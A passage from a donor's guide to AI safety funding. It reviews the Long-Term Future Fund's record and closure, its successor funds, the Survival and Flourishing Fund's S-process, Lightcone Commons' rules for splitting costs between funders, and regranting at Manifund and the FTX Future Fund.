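The threshold at the time fell between the second and third rows, so a small gift would have gone to projects near that line. The average grant was better than those projects, and the managers cared little about the grants in the last row. The scores were precise only near the threshold, so the ranking of the best projects is less reliable than the ranking of the borderline ones.

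Open Philanthropy was then adding $2 to every $1 that others gave. The managers told donors to give elsewhere if another group's next dollar did more good by some factor between one and three, depending on what they thought of Open Philanthropy's other spending. If *g* is the good that an extra dollar did at the fund, and *f* the good that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with a dollar, then each dollar a donor gave did this much:

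3*g* − 2*f*

To a donor who thought Open Philanthropy's alternatives were just as good, the match added nothing, and a gift of *g* was worth *g*. The gift was worth 3*g* to a donor who thought the alternatives worthless, and 1.4*g* to one who thought them 80% as good. The match ran until donors had used it up.

In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more disguised examples of grant applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Seven were about AI and two about the security of biotechnology. The smallest, at $6,000, was for someone with a job in industry to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The largest, at $175,000, was for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. The median was $50,000. One researcher requested $60,000 for six months of work on deception in language models. At that rate, $1,000 would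 fund about three days.

Those applicants look stronger than the ones Zhang had described a year earlier, when a typical borderline applicant was a recent graduate of a leading university whose proposal excited a mentor but not the managers. The 2024 descriptions may be flattering, since they read like summaries of the applicants' own claims. Still, a donor could use the list to decide whether such applicants were worth funding, which very few charities make possible.

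When LessWrong users asked for assurances that the fund would not make things worse, several of its managers replied that they could not offer strong ones. Some alignment research also makes AI more useful, and so could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. The managers had this worry about a $40,000 grant to turn research on steering language models into academic papers. They made the grant anyway, and Zhang thought this was probably the right decision.

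### What outsiders found

Sempere checked on the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds at least two years later. He searched for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, followed up with a few of them, and compared what he found with what the grant was for. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
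|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. The share rises to 65% without the six that Sempere could not judge, which had received more than a third of the money. He first took a lack of online results as a sign of failure, but changed his mind after learning that some grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees who had already done similar work for free did better than newcomers.

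One clear success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so the grant cost very little per view. Sempere could not tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. This problem limits his whole review, because a project can do everything it promised and still have no effect on the danger from AI. The review shows that the early managers mostly chose people who did what they promised, with a failure rate that seems reasonable for speculative grants. Donors can learn less from it about later years, when the fund had different managers and many more applications.

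Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and runs a donation platform, evaluated the fund's methods rather than its results. Its researchers listed the questions that would determine whether to recommend the fund, asked the managers to comment on them, and then investigated. According to its report *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), this took about ten working days per organisation, including planning and correspondence. The researchers concluded that the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process and plenty of room for more funding. Giving What We Can made the fund a top recommendation and gave it half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund, but criticised the fund's slow replies and patchy records of why it had made its grants.

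The other half went to Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, found Longview's process better than the Long-Term Future Fund's but could not say which fund did more good with an extra dollar. Longview made fewer, larger grants, mostly to established groups, and investigated each one more thoroughly. Its grants were more likely to replace money that Open Philanthropy or Longview's own rich clients would otherwise have given, while the Long-Term Future Fund more often paid for projects nobody else would have supported.

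These recommendations deserve only moderate weight. The researchers examined just two funds in this field and had little expertise in it, as Townsend admits. Giving What We Can had also helped set up the Longview fund and written its publicity. In 2023 all three organisations belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend disclosed the conflict, and Giving What We Can stopped writing the publicity partway through the review.

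### Slow replies and missing reports

From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund waited 29 days, though some waited far longer, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023). The average over the fund's history was 54 days, close to the eight-week maximum given on its website. One applicant commented on the fund's *long term future fund april 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) that they had applied in April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. A manager apologised for missing the emails.

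The managers disagreed about how bad this was. When Ryan Carey, a critic on the forum, said that the fund could not "get it together on a basic level", Zhang called the remark fair. Parikh disagreed, saying that he had heard the same complaints about other funders and that a mostly part-time team had assessed over 1,000 applications in 16 months. Habryka blamed a roughly fivefold rise in applications. Another commenter replied that the rise had lasted between eight months and two years, which was long enough for the fund to adapt. Abraham Rowe, who had raised money for ordinary nonprofits, guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders managed.

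Rowe's comparison suits organisations better than individuals. A charity with reserves can wait three months for an answer, but a researcher whose salary depends on the grant may have to take another job. Promising that researcher a quick answer and then missing the date can do more harm than stating a longer wait at the start. The fund corrected its application form in the autumn of 2023 and urged people who needed a quick decision to apply elsewhere as well.

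Decisions seem to have sped up afterwards. Managers later reported a median decision time of 20 days across all of EA Funds for applications from the previous 90 days. Critics pointed out that such figures are flawed because nobody who applied within the last 90 days can have waited longer than 90 days. Counting only older applications would have fixed this.

Donors also complained that the fund had become less open about its grants. The managers had once explained many grants in detail, but after the report on 2021 Bergal stopped requiring this and listed the grants in a database instead. She also let recipients keep their grants private. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 recipients did so, with grants worth $1.41 million, or 11% of the total. Bergal saw a trade-off between informing the public and making more good grants, and thought the grants mattered more. This was a defensible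 use of limited time, but donors had to trust the managers more because they had less to check, and the fund had few other ways to show that it was spending their money well.

Longer write-ups returned in 2023. In the following 11 months, 25 recipients asked for anonymity in the public report and another 13 asked the fund to leave them out of it. Zhang had become a little more sceptical of these requests. The option was meant to protect people's privacy or keep dangerous information secret, but he suspected that some recipients just found having a public funder annoying.

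### Why the managers closed the fund

People had talked about replacing the fund since at least early 2022. Zhang joined nearly full-time in 2023, partly because he no longer believed a replacement would come. By 2026 several other funders were making small grants for research, training and policy work. Parikh, who led the fund by then, decided with the other managers to stop.

He gave several reasons. The managers thought they could do more good elsewhere, often in closely related work, such as Habryka's new grant programme, Lightcone Commons. Parikh also doubted that the field's greatest need was more time spent evaluating grants. He thought the field had a greater shortage of people who notice important ideas that others have missed, and that reading applications full-time was a poor way to develop that ability.

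The law was another obstacle, because a charity has to take more care over grants to individuals, companies and groups that work close to politics. Many of the grants Parikh liked best were of this kind. Such grants took up a disproportionate share of staff time at the Centre for Effective Altruism and exposed it to legal and reputational risk. Parikh found himself choosing which grants to consider based on what the Centre could easily handle. He thought its caution was reasonable but did not want to be constrained by it.

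The managers chose not to hand the fund to a new team under the old name, because they thought its reputation reflected the judgement of particular people and a different team would not have earned it.

About a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, roughly $1 million, went to a new fund at EA Funds, which suggests the total was about $4 million. The old managers kept control of the rest and planned to give most of it out through Lightcone Commons, which waived its 5% fee. This seems fair to past donors, who had trusted these managers in particular. Donors who gave mainly to reduce pandemic risk have more reason to be disappointed, since the new fund supports biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI.

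### Whether to use a fund at all

EA Funds argues that donating through a fund has advantages over giving alone. Individual donors mostly hear about groups with good publicity, which tend to need the money least. Fund managers see thousands of applications and learn how similar projects turned out. They can also spread the cost of checks, payments and paperwork over many grants.

The old fund's history supports the first point best. Bergal estimated that only about 10% of its better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, and few small donors would have come across the rest. The fund's managers relied on people they knew, which weakened this advantage but did not remove it. There is less evidence on expertise, because nobody has compared the fund's grants with what careful individuals would have chosen. On overhead, the fund passed on every dollar donated for grants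 and raised money for its running costs separately. But it kept those costs low by using part-time managers, which also caused most of its delays.

EA Funds is promoting its own product here, but it accepts that some well-connected donors can do better alone.

### What is open to small donors now

The direct successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time with advice from Parikh. When it launched, the fund was hiring a second full-time grantmaker. Grants usually fall between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Its seed money would pay for about 24 grants of the old fund's average size, so early donations could noticeably increase how much the fund can do. EA Funds expects most grants to achieve little and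 a few to make up for the rest.

Lundin has promised quarterly reports that give figures on reply times and explain selected grants. The first is due before the end of 2026 and does not seem to have appeared by early December. Until it does, donors can judge the fund only by its plan and team. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists the new fund but does not recommend it, because the favourable 2023 verdict was about different people. A review will probably follow in early 2027. Giving What We Can takes some encouragement from the old managers' decision to hand over $1 million that they could have granted themselves. That is a reasonable inference, although Parikh is not a neutral judge because he is an adviser.

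Some of the old managers still make grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which began in December 2023 and supports technical research, policy work and training (ARM Fund, *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, 2023). It has tended to seek out projects, for instance in information security, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund mostly waited for applications. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that Habryka runs, hosts the fund, and donors can join a quarterly mailing list that includes its grants, according to the donation page *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*. Little information about its grants is public. On a copy of its website at Granted AI, a directory of grants, the fund promises detailed announcements but gives examples from the team's work at the Long-Term Future Fund instead. The copy may be out of date, so a donor should ask for a recent list of grants.

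Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page says that the fund is closing and takes no new donations. The fund had granted over $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors since August 2022. Longview decided that a public fund needed too much attention and that it was better at advising major donors. It still runs private funds for people who give over $100,000.

| Fund | Staffing | Grant size | Disclosure | Track record |
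|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Mostly part-time | About $42,000 on average | Database, occasional long reports, some private grants | Over 820 grants and two outside reviews |
| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Database, with quarterly reports promised | None yet |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Part-time | Unclear | Quarterly mailing list | Mostly the team's earlier grants |
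| Emerging Challenges Fund (closing) | Longview's grantmakers | $50,000 to $210,000 per organisation in 2024, plus $733,000 shared by six European groups | Annual reports | Over $3.5 million granted and one outside review |

Longview refers its former donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, though Longview has not examined that fund in depth. In 2023 the fund planned to split its money equally between the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund. Neither of those two funds now takes donations, so donors may want to ask where the Risks and Resilience Fund sends its money before giving to it.

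The choice between the two specialist funds depends mainly on whether a donor trusts the old managers. Donors who do can follow them to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. For everyone else, the Transformative AI Fund has the better plan, which includes full-time staff to answer applicants and regular reports for donors to check. Waiting a few weeks for the first report does little harm, except perhaps to an American who wants to deduct the gift for 2026 and must give by 31 December.

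## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund planned to give away most of its leftover money through Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders share applications, evaluators and costs. Habryka's nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, launched it in the summer of 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used the same method since 2019, mainly to help Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, decide where to donate. Neither programme is designed for someone with $1,000 to give, but a small donor who trusts the evaluators' judgement can copy some of their choices for free.

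### How the S-process works

Many grant committees vote on one project at a time. The S-process, short for "simulation process", instead asks each evaluator how much good the next dollar would do at a project, given the money it already has. The answer is a curve, which usually starts high and falls as the project covers its most pressing needs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the process, which runs roughly like this:

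1. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, draw a curve for each project they assess.
2. The funder draws curves for the evaluators, showing how much the funder values each further dollar spent on each one's advice.
3. Software divides the money among the evaluators and spends each share wherever that evaluator's curves are highest.
4. The evaluators discuss the projects with each other and revise their curves, and the funder can revise too.
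5. The funder makes some last adjustments and settles the grants.

Suppose an evaluator has $100,000 to divide between a research group and a training course. The first dollar does 10 units of good at the research group and 6 at the course, and each $20,000 a project receives lowers the value of its next dollar by one unit. The software gives the first $80,000 to the research group, at which point the group's next dollar would also do 6 units of good. It then splits the remaining $20,000 equally, so the research group ends up with $90,000 and the course with $10,000.

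Now suppose another evaluator has already given the research group $90,000. The software uses the same curves to calculate that the first evaluator should give $45,000 to the research group and $55,000 to the course. It needs no further input from the evaluator, whereas a fixed list of grants would now be out of date.

A project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to get funding, since each evaluator's share is allocated according to that evaluator's own curves. The Long-Term Future Fund also tended to favour projects with one enthusiastic backer, but a sceptic's low score could still block a project there, whereas in the S-process a sceptic can only decline to fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund slightly reduces this effect by adding an artificial evaluator whose curves are the average of everyone else's.

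### Splitting the bill

With several funders, the software also needs a way to divide the cost. Unlike investors, who want to be early, donors who like the same charity would each prefer to go last, because someone else may already have covered the cost. In Lightcone Commons, funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away in that round (Habryka, 2026). If one funder wants the project to receive more than the others do, that funder alone pays the difference.

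Suppose Ann has $600,000 and wants to fund a project up to $100,000, while Ben has $300,000 and wants to fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so Ann pays $66,667 and Ben pays $33,333. Ben then pays the next $50,000 himself, for a total of $83,333. Without the rule, Ann would have paid $100,000 if she had gone first and nothing if Ben had gone first.

If Ann doesn't have time to study projects, she can hand her budget to an evaluator. The calculation then uses the evaluator's preferences instead of hers to allocate her $600,000.

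| Who decides | Ann pays | Ben pays | Project gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben each choose for themselves | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| Ann defers to an evaluator who would go up to $120,000 | $80,000 | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Both defer to that evaluator | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Ann defers to an evaluator who would give nothing | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

In the second row, Ann's decision to defer saves Ben $13,333 and leaves the project with the same amount. In the last row, her decision costs him $66,667. Because one funder's change can alter what everyone else owes, a round closes only when every funder has approved their final list. Funders then have two months to pay, and Habryka bans anyone who doesn't from all later rounds.

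Funders can game the rule to some extent. Ben could pretend to have no interest in the project, let Ann pay $100,000, and quietly send the project $50,000 outside the platform. The project would still get $150,000, and Ben would save $33,333. Or Ann could bring only half of her money to the round, which would make their budgets equal and cut her share of the first $100,000 to $50,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, accepts that people can game the system a little but thinks they cannot do so without being obvious (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026). He is probably right about a funder who does this in every round, but a funder who did it once would look much like one who had lost interest.

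### Tallinn's money and the 2025 round

The totals below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its 2025 and 2026 round pages. They add up to about $146 million through the end of 2025.

| Year | Total, $ million | Estimate beforehand, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | 2.0 | 1–2 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 3.3–4.5 |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 17–22 |
| 2022 | 18.1 | 13–18 |
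| 2023 | 42.3, including 9.6 through a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants | 19–31 |
| 2024 | 24.0 | 6–19 |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 10–20 |
| 2026 | Due in autumn | 20–40 |

Twelve evaluators took part in 2025, three of them anonymously. Six worked on a Main Track, three on a Fairness Track for work on using AI to help people with little power, and three on a Freedom Track for work on stopping AI from concentrating authority. They recommended $34.33 million, all of it from Tallinn. About $29 million, or 86%, went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The rest went to other causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting.

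The Freedom Track's evaluators directed $13.99 million, far more than the $2 million to $4 million the organisers had expected, while the Fairness Track's evaluators directed $1.8 million, slightly less than expected. Evaluators often backed projects outside their own track, so a track's name is a poor guide to what its evaluators funded. These totals show how much depends on the funder's trust in particular people, since Tallinn's curves determine how much each evaluator can spend.

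A recommendation of $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, went through even though at least two evaluators publicly disowned it. One enthusiastic evaluator can outweigh any number who think a project should not exist. That is appropriate if the worst outcome is wasted money, but less reassuring for projects that might do harm, such as research that speeds up dangerous AI.

A funding round takes six to eight months, but applicants can get money sooner through an advance, called a speculation grant. Individuals chosen by Tallinn or the fund's advisers can approve an advance, which usually arrives within a month of approval. The fund later subtracts the advance from the amount the evaluators recommend. If the advance was larger, the applicant keeps all of it. The Secure AI Project, for example, had received $520,000 when the evaluators settled on $383,000, so it kept the extra $137,000.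 Over 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had received an advance, so in practice the people who approve advances screen applications first.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce the results of its main 2026 round in September and of three smaller rounds by the end of November. The smaller rounds are for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each. If the fund keeps to its plan, these rounds will take about 30% of the year's money, so AI's share will probably fall. But the fund's totals have gone well over its estimates in each of the last three years, so the plan is only a rough guide.

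### When a match adds money

More than a quarter of the 2025 total depended on what other people gave. Tallinn had begun to make matching pledges, which added a set amount for each dollar a group raised elsewhere before a deadline, up to a limit. With a pledge of $100,000 at a rate of 2, a group that raised $50,000 would collect the full $100,000. Groups picked their own rates, from 0.25 to 4. Of the 29 groups on the published list, 22 chose a rate of 1. Together the 29 had to raise about $15.4 million to collect the full $8.8 million.

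A match like this sounds as if it doubles a gift. Whether it does depends on what would happen to the pledge otherwise. If other donors are going to use it up before the deadline, the gift adds only itself. If they aren't, the gift moves some of Tallinn's money to the group from whatever else he would have funded. Let *m* be the matching rate, *p* the chance that the pledge would not run out without this gift, *g* the good an extra dollar does at the group, and *f* the good it does in Tallinn's next-best use. Each dollar given then does this much:

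*g* + *p* × *m* × (*g* − *f*)

When *p* is 1 and *m* is 2, this is 3*g* − 2*f*, the same as for Open Philanthropy's match at the Long-Term Future Fund. In a more typical case, the match rate is 1, there is an even chance that the pledge would run out anyway, and the next-best use of the money is 80% as good. The gift is then worth 1.1*g*, so the match adds 10% to its value rather than 100%.

Donations matched at a high rate rarely have a high chance of affecting how much matching money is paid out. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3, so it could collect $270,000 by raising only $90,000 from outsiders, which a few donors could have given in a week. Lightcone Infrastructure chose a rate of 0.25 and had to raise $2 million to collect $500,000. A donation to Lightcone was more likely to increase the match, but each dollar could bring in at most 25 cents.

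The pledges also affected the grants, because the software gave applicants a better score if they accepted a match, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. This makes sense if the match persuades people to give, but not if the group would have raised the money anyway. FAR.AI needed about $2.9 million from outsiders to collect its $719,000, and it has raised far more than that, so the pledge may have changed very little.

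Lightcone Commons has dropped the bonus, and its evaluators treat a match like any other evidence about a project. A past grantee welcomed this in the comments on Habryka's announcement, saying that much matching money would be given anyway. The grantee also pointed out that large funders could match each other, or even themselves, if Tallinn's gift through one programme unlocked his pledge through the other.

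The last of the 2025 deadlines passed on 30 September, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the programme for 2026, so donors will see these pledges again. Anyone who sees a new match should ask the group how much of it is left, when it expires and who else is likely to give. If the group expects to fill the match anyway, that is a reason to give to another group.

### Lightcone Commons

Tallinn is still the largest funder on the new platform, but no longer the only one. When Habryka announced it, he had this tentative list for the first round:

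| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | Over $3 million and over $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

Tallinn's condition was itself a kind of match. The other funders had tentatively planned to give about $14.3 million, well above what he required, so none of the smaller funders could claim to have caused him to give.

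The platform is open to people who give away $100,000 or more a year and think there is a good chance they will give at least $50,000 in the coming round. They can see the applications and most of the evaluations before committing any money. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for a funder who needs to decide which evaluators to trust and about 50 for one who wants to pick projects directly. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator might need only two or three hours.

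The first evaluators included Habryka and Mowshowitz, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Parikh and the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand also joined. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that follows their advice, and the platform takes another 3%. Both fees are added to the grant, so an $80,000 grant costs the funder $84,000. A $20 million round would earn the evaluators $400,000 and the platform $600,000. These fees are low compared with the cost of hiring staff, but evaluators earn nothing for advising a funder to keep the money for next year.

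| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual applicants | Only through a charity that agrees to receive the money | Can apply directly |
| Evaluators' reading | Must at least skim every eligible application | Can stick to what they know |
| Meetings between evaluators | Required | Optional |
| Advance grant before the round | Nearly always needed | Not needed |
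| Time to a decision | Months | About two months, with faster rounds planned |

Lightcone Commons also offers advances, which let a funder give someone a budget to make grants immediately, much as regrantors do on Manifund. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, $10,000 goes back into the person's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. People can therefore keep making grants if they spot good projects early, but their budget runs out if they back projects nobody else wants to fund.

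Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round and promised recommendations by about 23 October. By mid-November the grants were final, and Lightcone Commons' home page, *The commons without the tragedy*, linked to a report on what the round had funded. That report is a better guide than the summer's list of funders, who could still have withdrawn or changed their amounts. People who apply to the Epistemics Fund, which the research organisation Ought sponsors, also enter the standard Lightcone round automatically, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

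### How far to trust the evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 had over 200 applications left after the first filter, and each evaluator was supposed to spend 30 hours on the round. That allowed at most nine minutes per application, without counting meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, as he has in every round (sometimes several times that), and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt "starved for time". He thought the process was breaking down under the number of applications, partly because the rules made evaluators return to all of them several times with little benefit.

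The fund responds that evaluators only have to skim each application. That is reasonable when an evaluator has followed an organisation for years and can quickly decide whether it deserves more. But newcomers lose the most, because in nine minutes an evaluator can do little more than check whether the applicants seem familiar.

Lightcone Commons asks evaluators for more time, at least 40 to 50 hours at first and 20 to 30 in each later round, and lets them ignore fields they don't know, as Mowshowitz plans to do. This should improve the assessments of the projects they choose to read, but no rule requires anyone to read the rest closely. Lightcone's staff screen every application and rate it from one to five stars. A commenter asked Habryka how much these ratings would affect funding. They could affect it because busy evaluators will be tempted to read the five-star applications first.

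Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when the people who know a field best also work in it. Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, were both evaluators in 2025, when MIRI received $1,607,000, the third-largest recommendation of the round. They sat on the Main Track, which supplied $46,000 of that sum, while the Freedom Track's evaluators supplied the other $1,561,000. Evaluators talk to each other across tracks, but the figures give no sign that the two men voted large sums to their own organisation.

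Lightcone Infrastructure is a harder case. It received $1,311,000 in the same round, through a process that used software it had helped build. It now runs the new platform, and its chief executive is one of the evaluators. One reader of Mowshowitz's post also wondered why an organisation that had so often seemed close to bankruptcy should coordinate everyone else's funding. The main safeguard is that funders choose whom to follow and can by default see every evaluator's ranked priorities. This protects funders fairly well but outsiders less, because outsiders see only what funders and evaluators decide to publish. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, publishes most of its recommendations, with the amount from each track.

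Mowshowitz also worries that people may stop speaking frankly to him because he can direct millions of dollars. His usefulness as an evaluator depends on hearing what they really think. He says this has not happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although he might not know if it had.

Another concern is the dependence on Tallinn, who in 2025 was the only funder, helped choose the people who approve advances, and could make grants that the process had not endorsed. But he has picked evaluators who disagree with each other and given them a lot of freedom. Besides the AI work, Habryka lists past grants for longevity research, legal rights for rivers and a pronatalist group. A single funder with varied advisers may well support a wider range of work than a committee of ten cautious funders.

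However, variety doesn't help if a crash in AI shares empties the budget. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that such a crash would hit both Tallinn and Moskovitz hard, and they account for about 60% of the money on Lightcone's tentative list. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on his draft relayed Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

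The platform also has no veto. Habryka wants people with opposed views to share costs where they agree and criticise each other where they don't, and he argues that a veto would make this impossible. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, compares the present mood with that of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund and others handed out money freely, and asks what Lightcone Commons could do to avoid a repeat. He would like a place to report bad behaviour but admits it might scare people off. A warning system like this seems more promising than a veto, which any one of a dozen strong-minded evaluators could use against projects they merely disliked.

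### What a small donor can use

The published recommendations are a free list of groups that passed several filters, and they roughly indicate who liked each group. For example, a donor who shares Mowshowitz's outlook could look first at the groups the Freedom Track backed in 2025, when he was one of its three evaluators. But the size of a grant is a poor guide to where the next $1,000 should go.

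The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) answers that question more directly. The fund reran its software with an extra $5 million and again with an extra $15 million to see which groups would get the money. It left out additions that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of the group's request.

| Group | Recommended in 2025 | Added with $5 million more | Added with $15 million more |
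|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, received the largest recommendation of the round but would have received 0.4% of the next $5 million. METR, which tests what AI models can do, received about a quarter as much but would have received more of the extra $15 million than any other group. The $5 million column matters more to a small donor because it shows where the evaluators wanted money to go next.

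The list is dated, and most of these groups will have new budgets for 2027, so it works best as a set of names to ask about. There should be demand for a newer version, since Mowshowitz said he would gladly have seen his choices in the 2026 round get vastly more money than the round had.

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can publish their own priorities, including how much of each recommendation the round filled, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. If a trusted evaluator publishes theirs, a project near the top with a large unfilled amount is about as good a tip as a small donor will find, and following it doesn't incur the 5% fee. Mowshowitz gave some top picks in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) on 1 December, in place of his usual yearly list of charities. In the same post he asks for $650,000 for Balsa Research, a policy group he helps to run, so that part is best read as a fundraising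 letter.

Donors who would rather not choose can use the platform indirectly by giving to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which accepts small gifts and was on the list for about $2 million in the first round. Before giving for that reason, they should ask whether the fund plans to join the next round, which is due to finish in January 2027.

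## Manifund and grants decided by one person

In regranting, a donor funds a budget, and a regrantor, someone who knows the field, spends it without asking a committee. People who hand out advances on Lightcone Commons also decide alone, but a later round checks their choices, and regranting has no such check. Manifund, a website where donors can also fund projects directly, has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023, and it publishes each grant with the regrantor's reasons. It took the idea from a much larger experiment funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

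### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and invited 21 people to be its first regrantors. According to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022), most would get between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend within about six months. They had to find projects and deal with recipients themselves. The fund's staff checked each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, then paid the recipient. The fund also paid the regrantors, based on how much they granted and how good the grants were, and kept the list of regrantors private.

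By April it had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them. The fund reported 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million in its June 2022 progress report. Of these, 110 were for less than $50,000 each and totaled $2 million, while the 11 largest totaled $23 million. AI projects received $11 million.

The staff were pleased with regranting because they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and because it took less than half as much of their time per dollar as their open call. The open call had drawn over 1,700 applications and funded 69. They usually approved a regrant within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The staff approved the grant within a day, in time for Leach to choose it over a job at a law firm.

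These results are weaker than they sound, because the staff were evaluating their own programme after less than four months. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants. The staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. That is a good sign about the grants' quality, but it suggests that the regrantors were more useful for finding projects than for backing ones the staff would have rejected.

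The staff planned a fuller review for the autumn. On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's team resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some university researchers never got their money, while others tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). A bankrupt company's estate can sometimes reclaim payments from the previous two years, a period that covered all the fund's grants because the fund was less than a year old. The board of Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had turned down a grant after checking the offer, the organisation's founder told Fortune (2022).

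The regrantors did not cause any of this, since they chose which grants to make but had no control over the source of the money. Manifund's regrantors are less likely to promise money they can't deliver, because donors pay it into a charity before anyone grants it.

### How Manifund works

One of the Future Fund's regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a website for betting play money on future events. Austin Chen, one of its founders, later started Manifund. He writes in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) that the Future Fund directly inspired much of Manifund's work. Manifund's programme is far smaller than the Future Fund's.

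| | Future Fund | Manifund |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February to mid-June 2022 | April 2025 to June 2026 |
| Regrantors | Over 100 | 13 |
| Budget each | $100,000 to a few million dollars | $100,000 to $350,000 |
| Grants | 168, worth about $31 million | 146, worth about $2 million |
| Average grant | About $185,000 | About $14,000 |
| Regrantors' names | Private | Public |

The Manifund budgets come from Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program* and the grant data from Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The median grant was about $6,500, but four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the money.

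Manifund (2025) compares choosing a regrantor to choosing an angel investor. It looks for people who have spotted good projects early, can spend at least five hours a month on grants, and know people or subjects that other funders miss. Most regrantors work in the field, including Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Joel Becker at METR. Manifund mostly avoids people who can already direct a large funder's money. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy, partly because Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000.

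A grant goes through these steps:

1. Someone posts a public proposal, or a regrantor approaches them and suggests one.
2. The regrantor decides how much to give and publishes the reasons.
3. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and charitable. They can veto it for any reason but usually defer to the regrantor.
4. The money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it.

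Manifund can pay out an urgent grant within a week of a regrantor recommending it. Many applicants will wait longer overall, because they first spend weeks hoping that a regrantor notices their proposal. Manifund is a 501(c)(3) charity, so Americans can deduct gifts that end up paying an individual researcher. It does not fund political campaigns and generally excludes lobbying.

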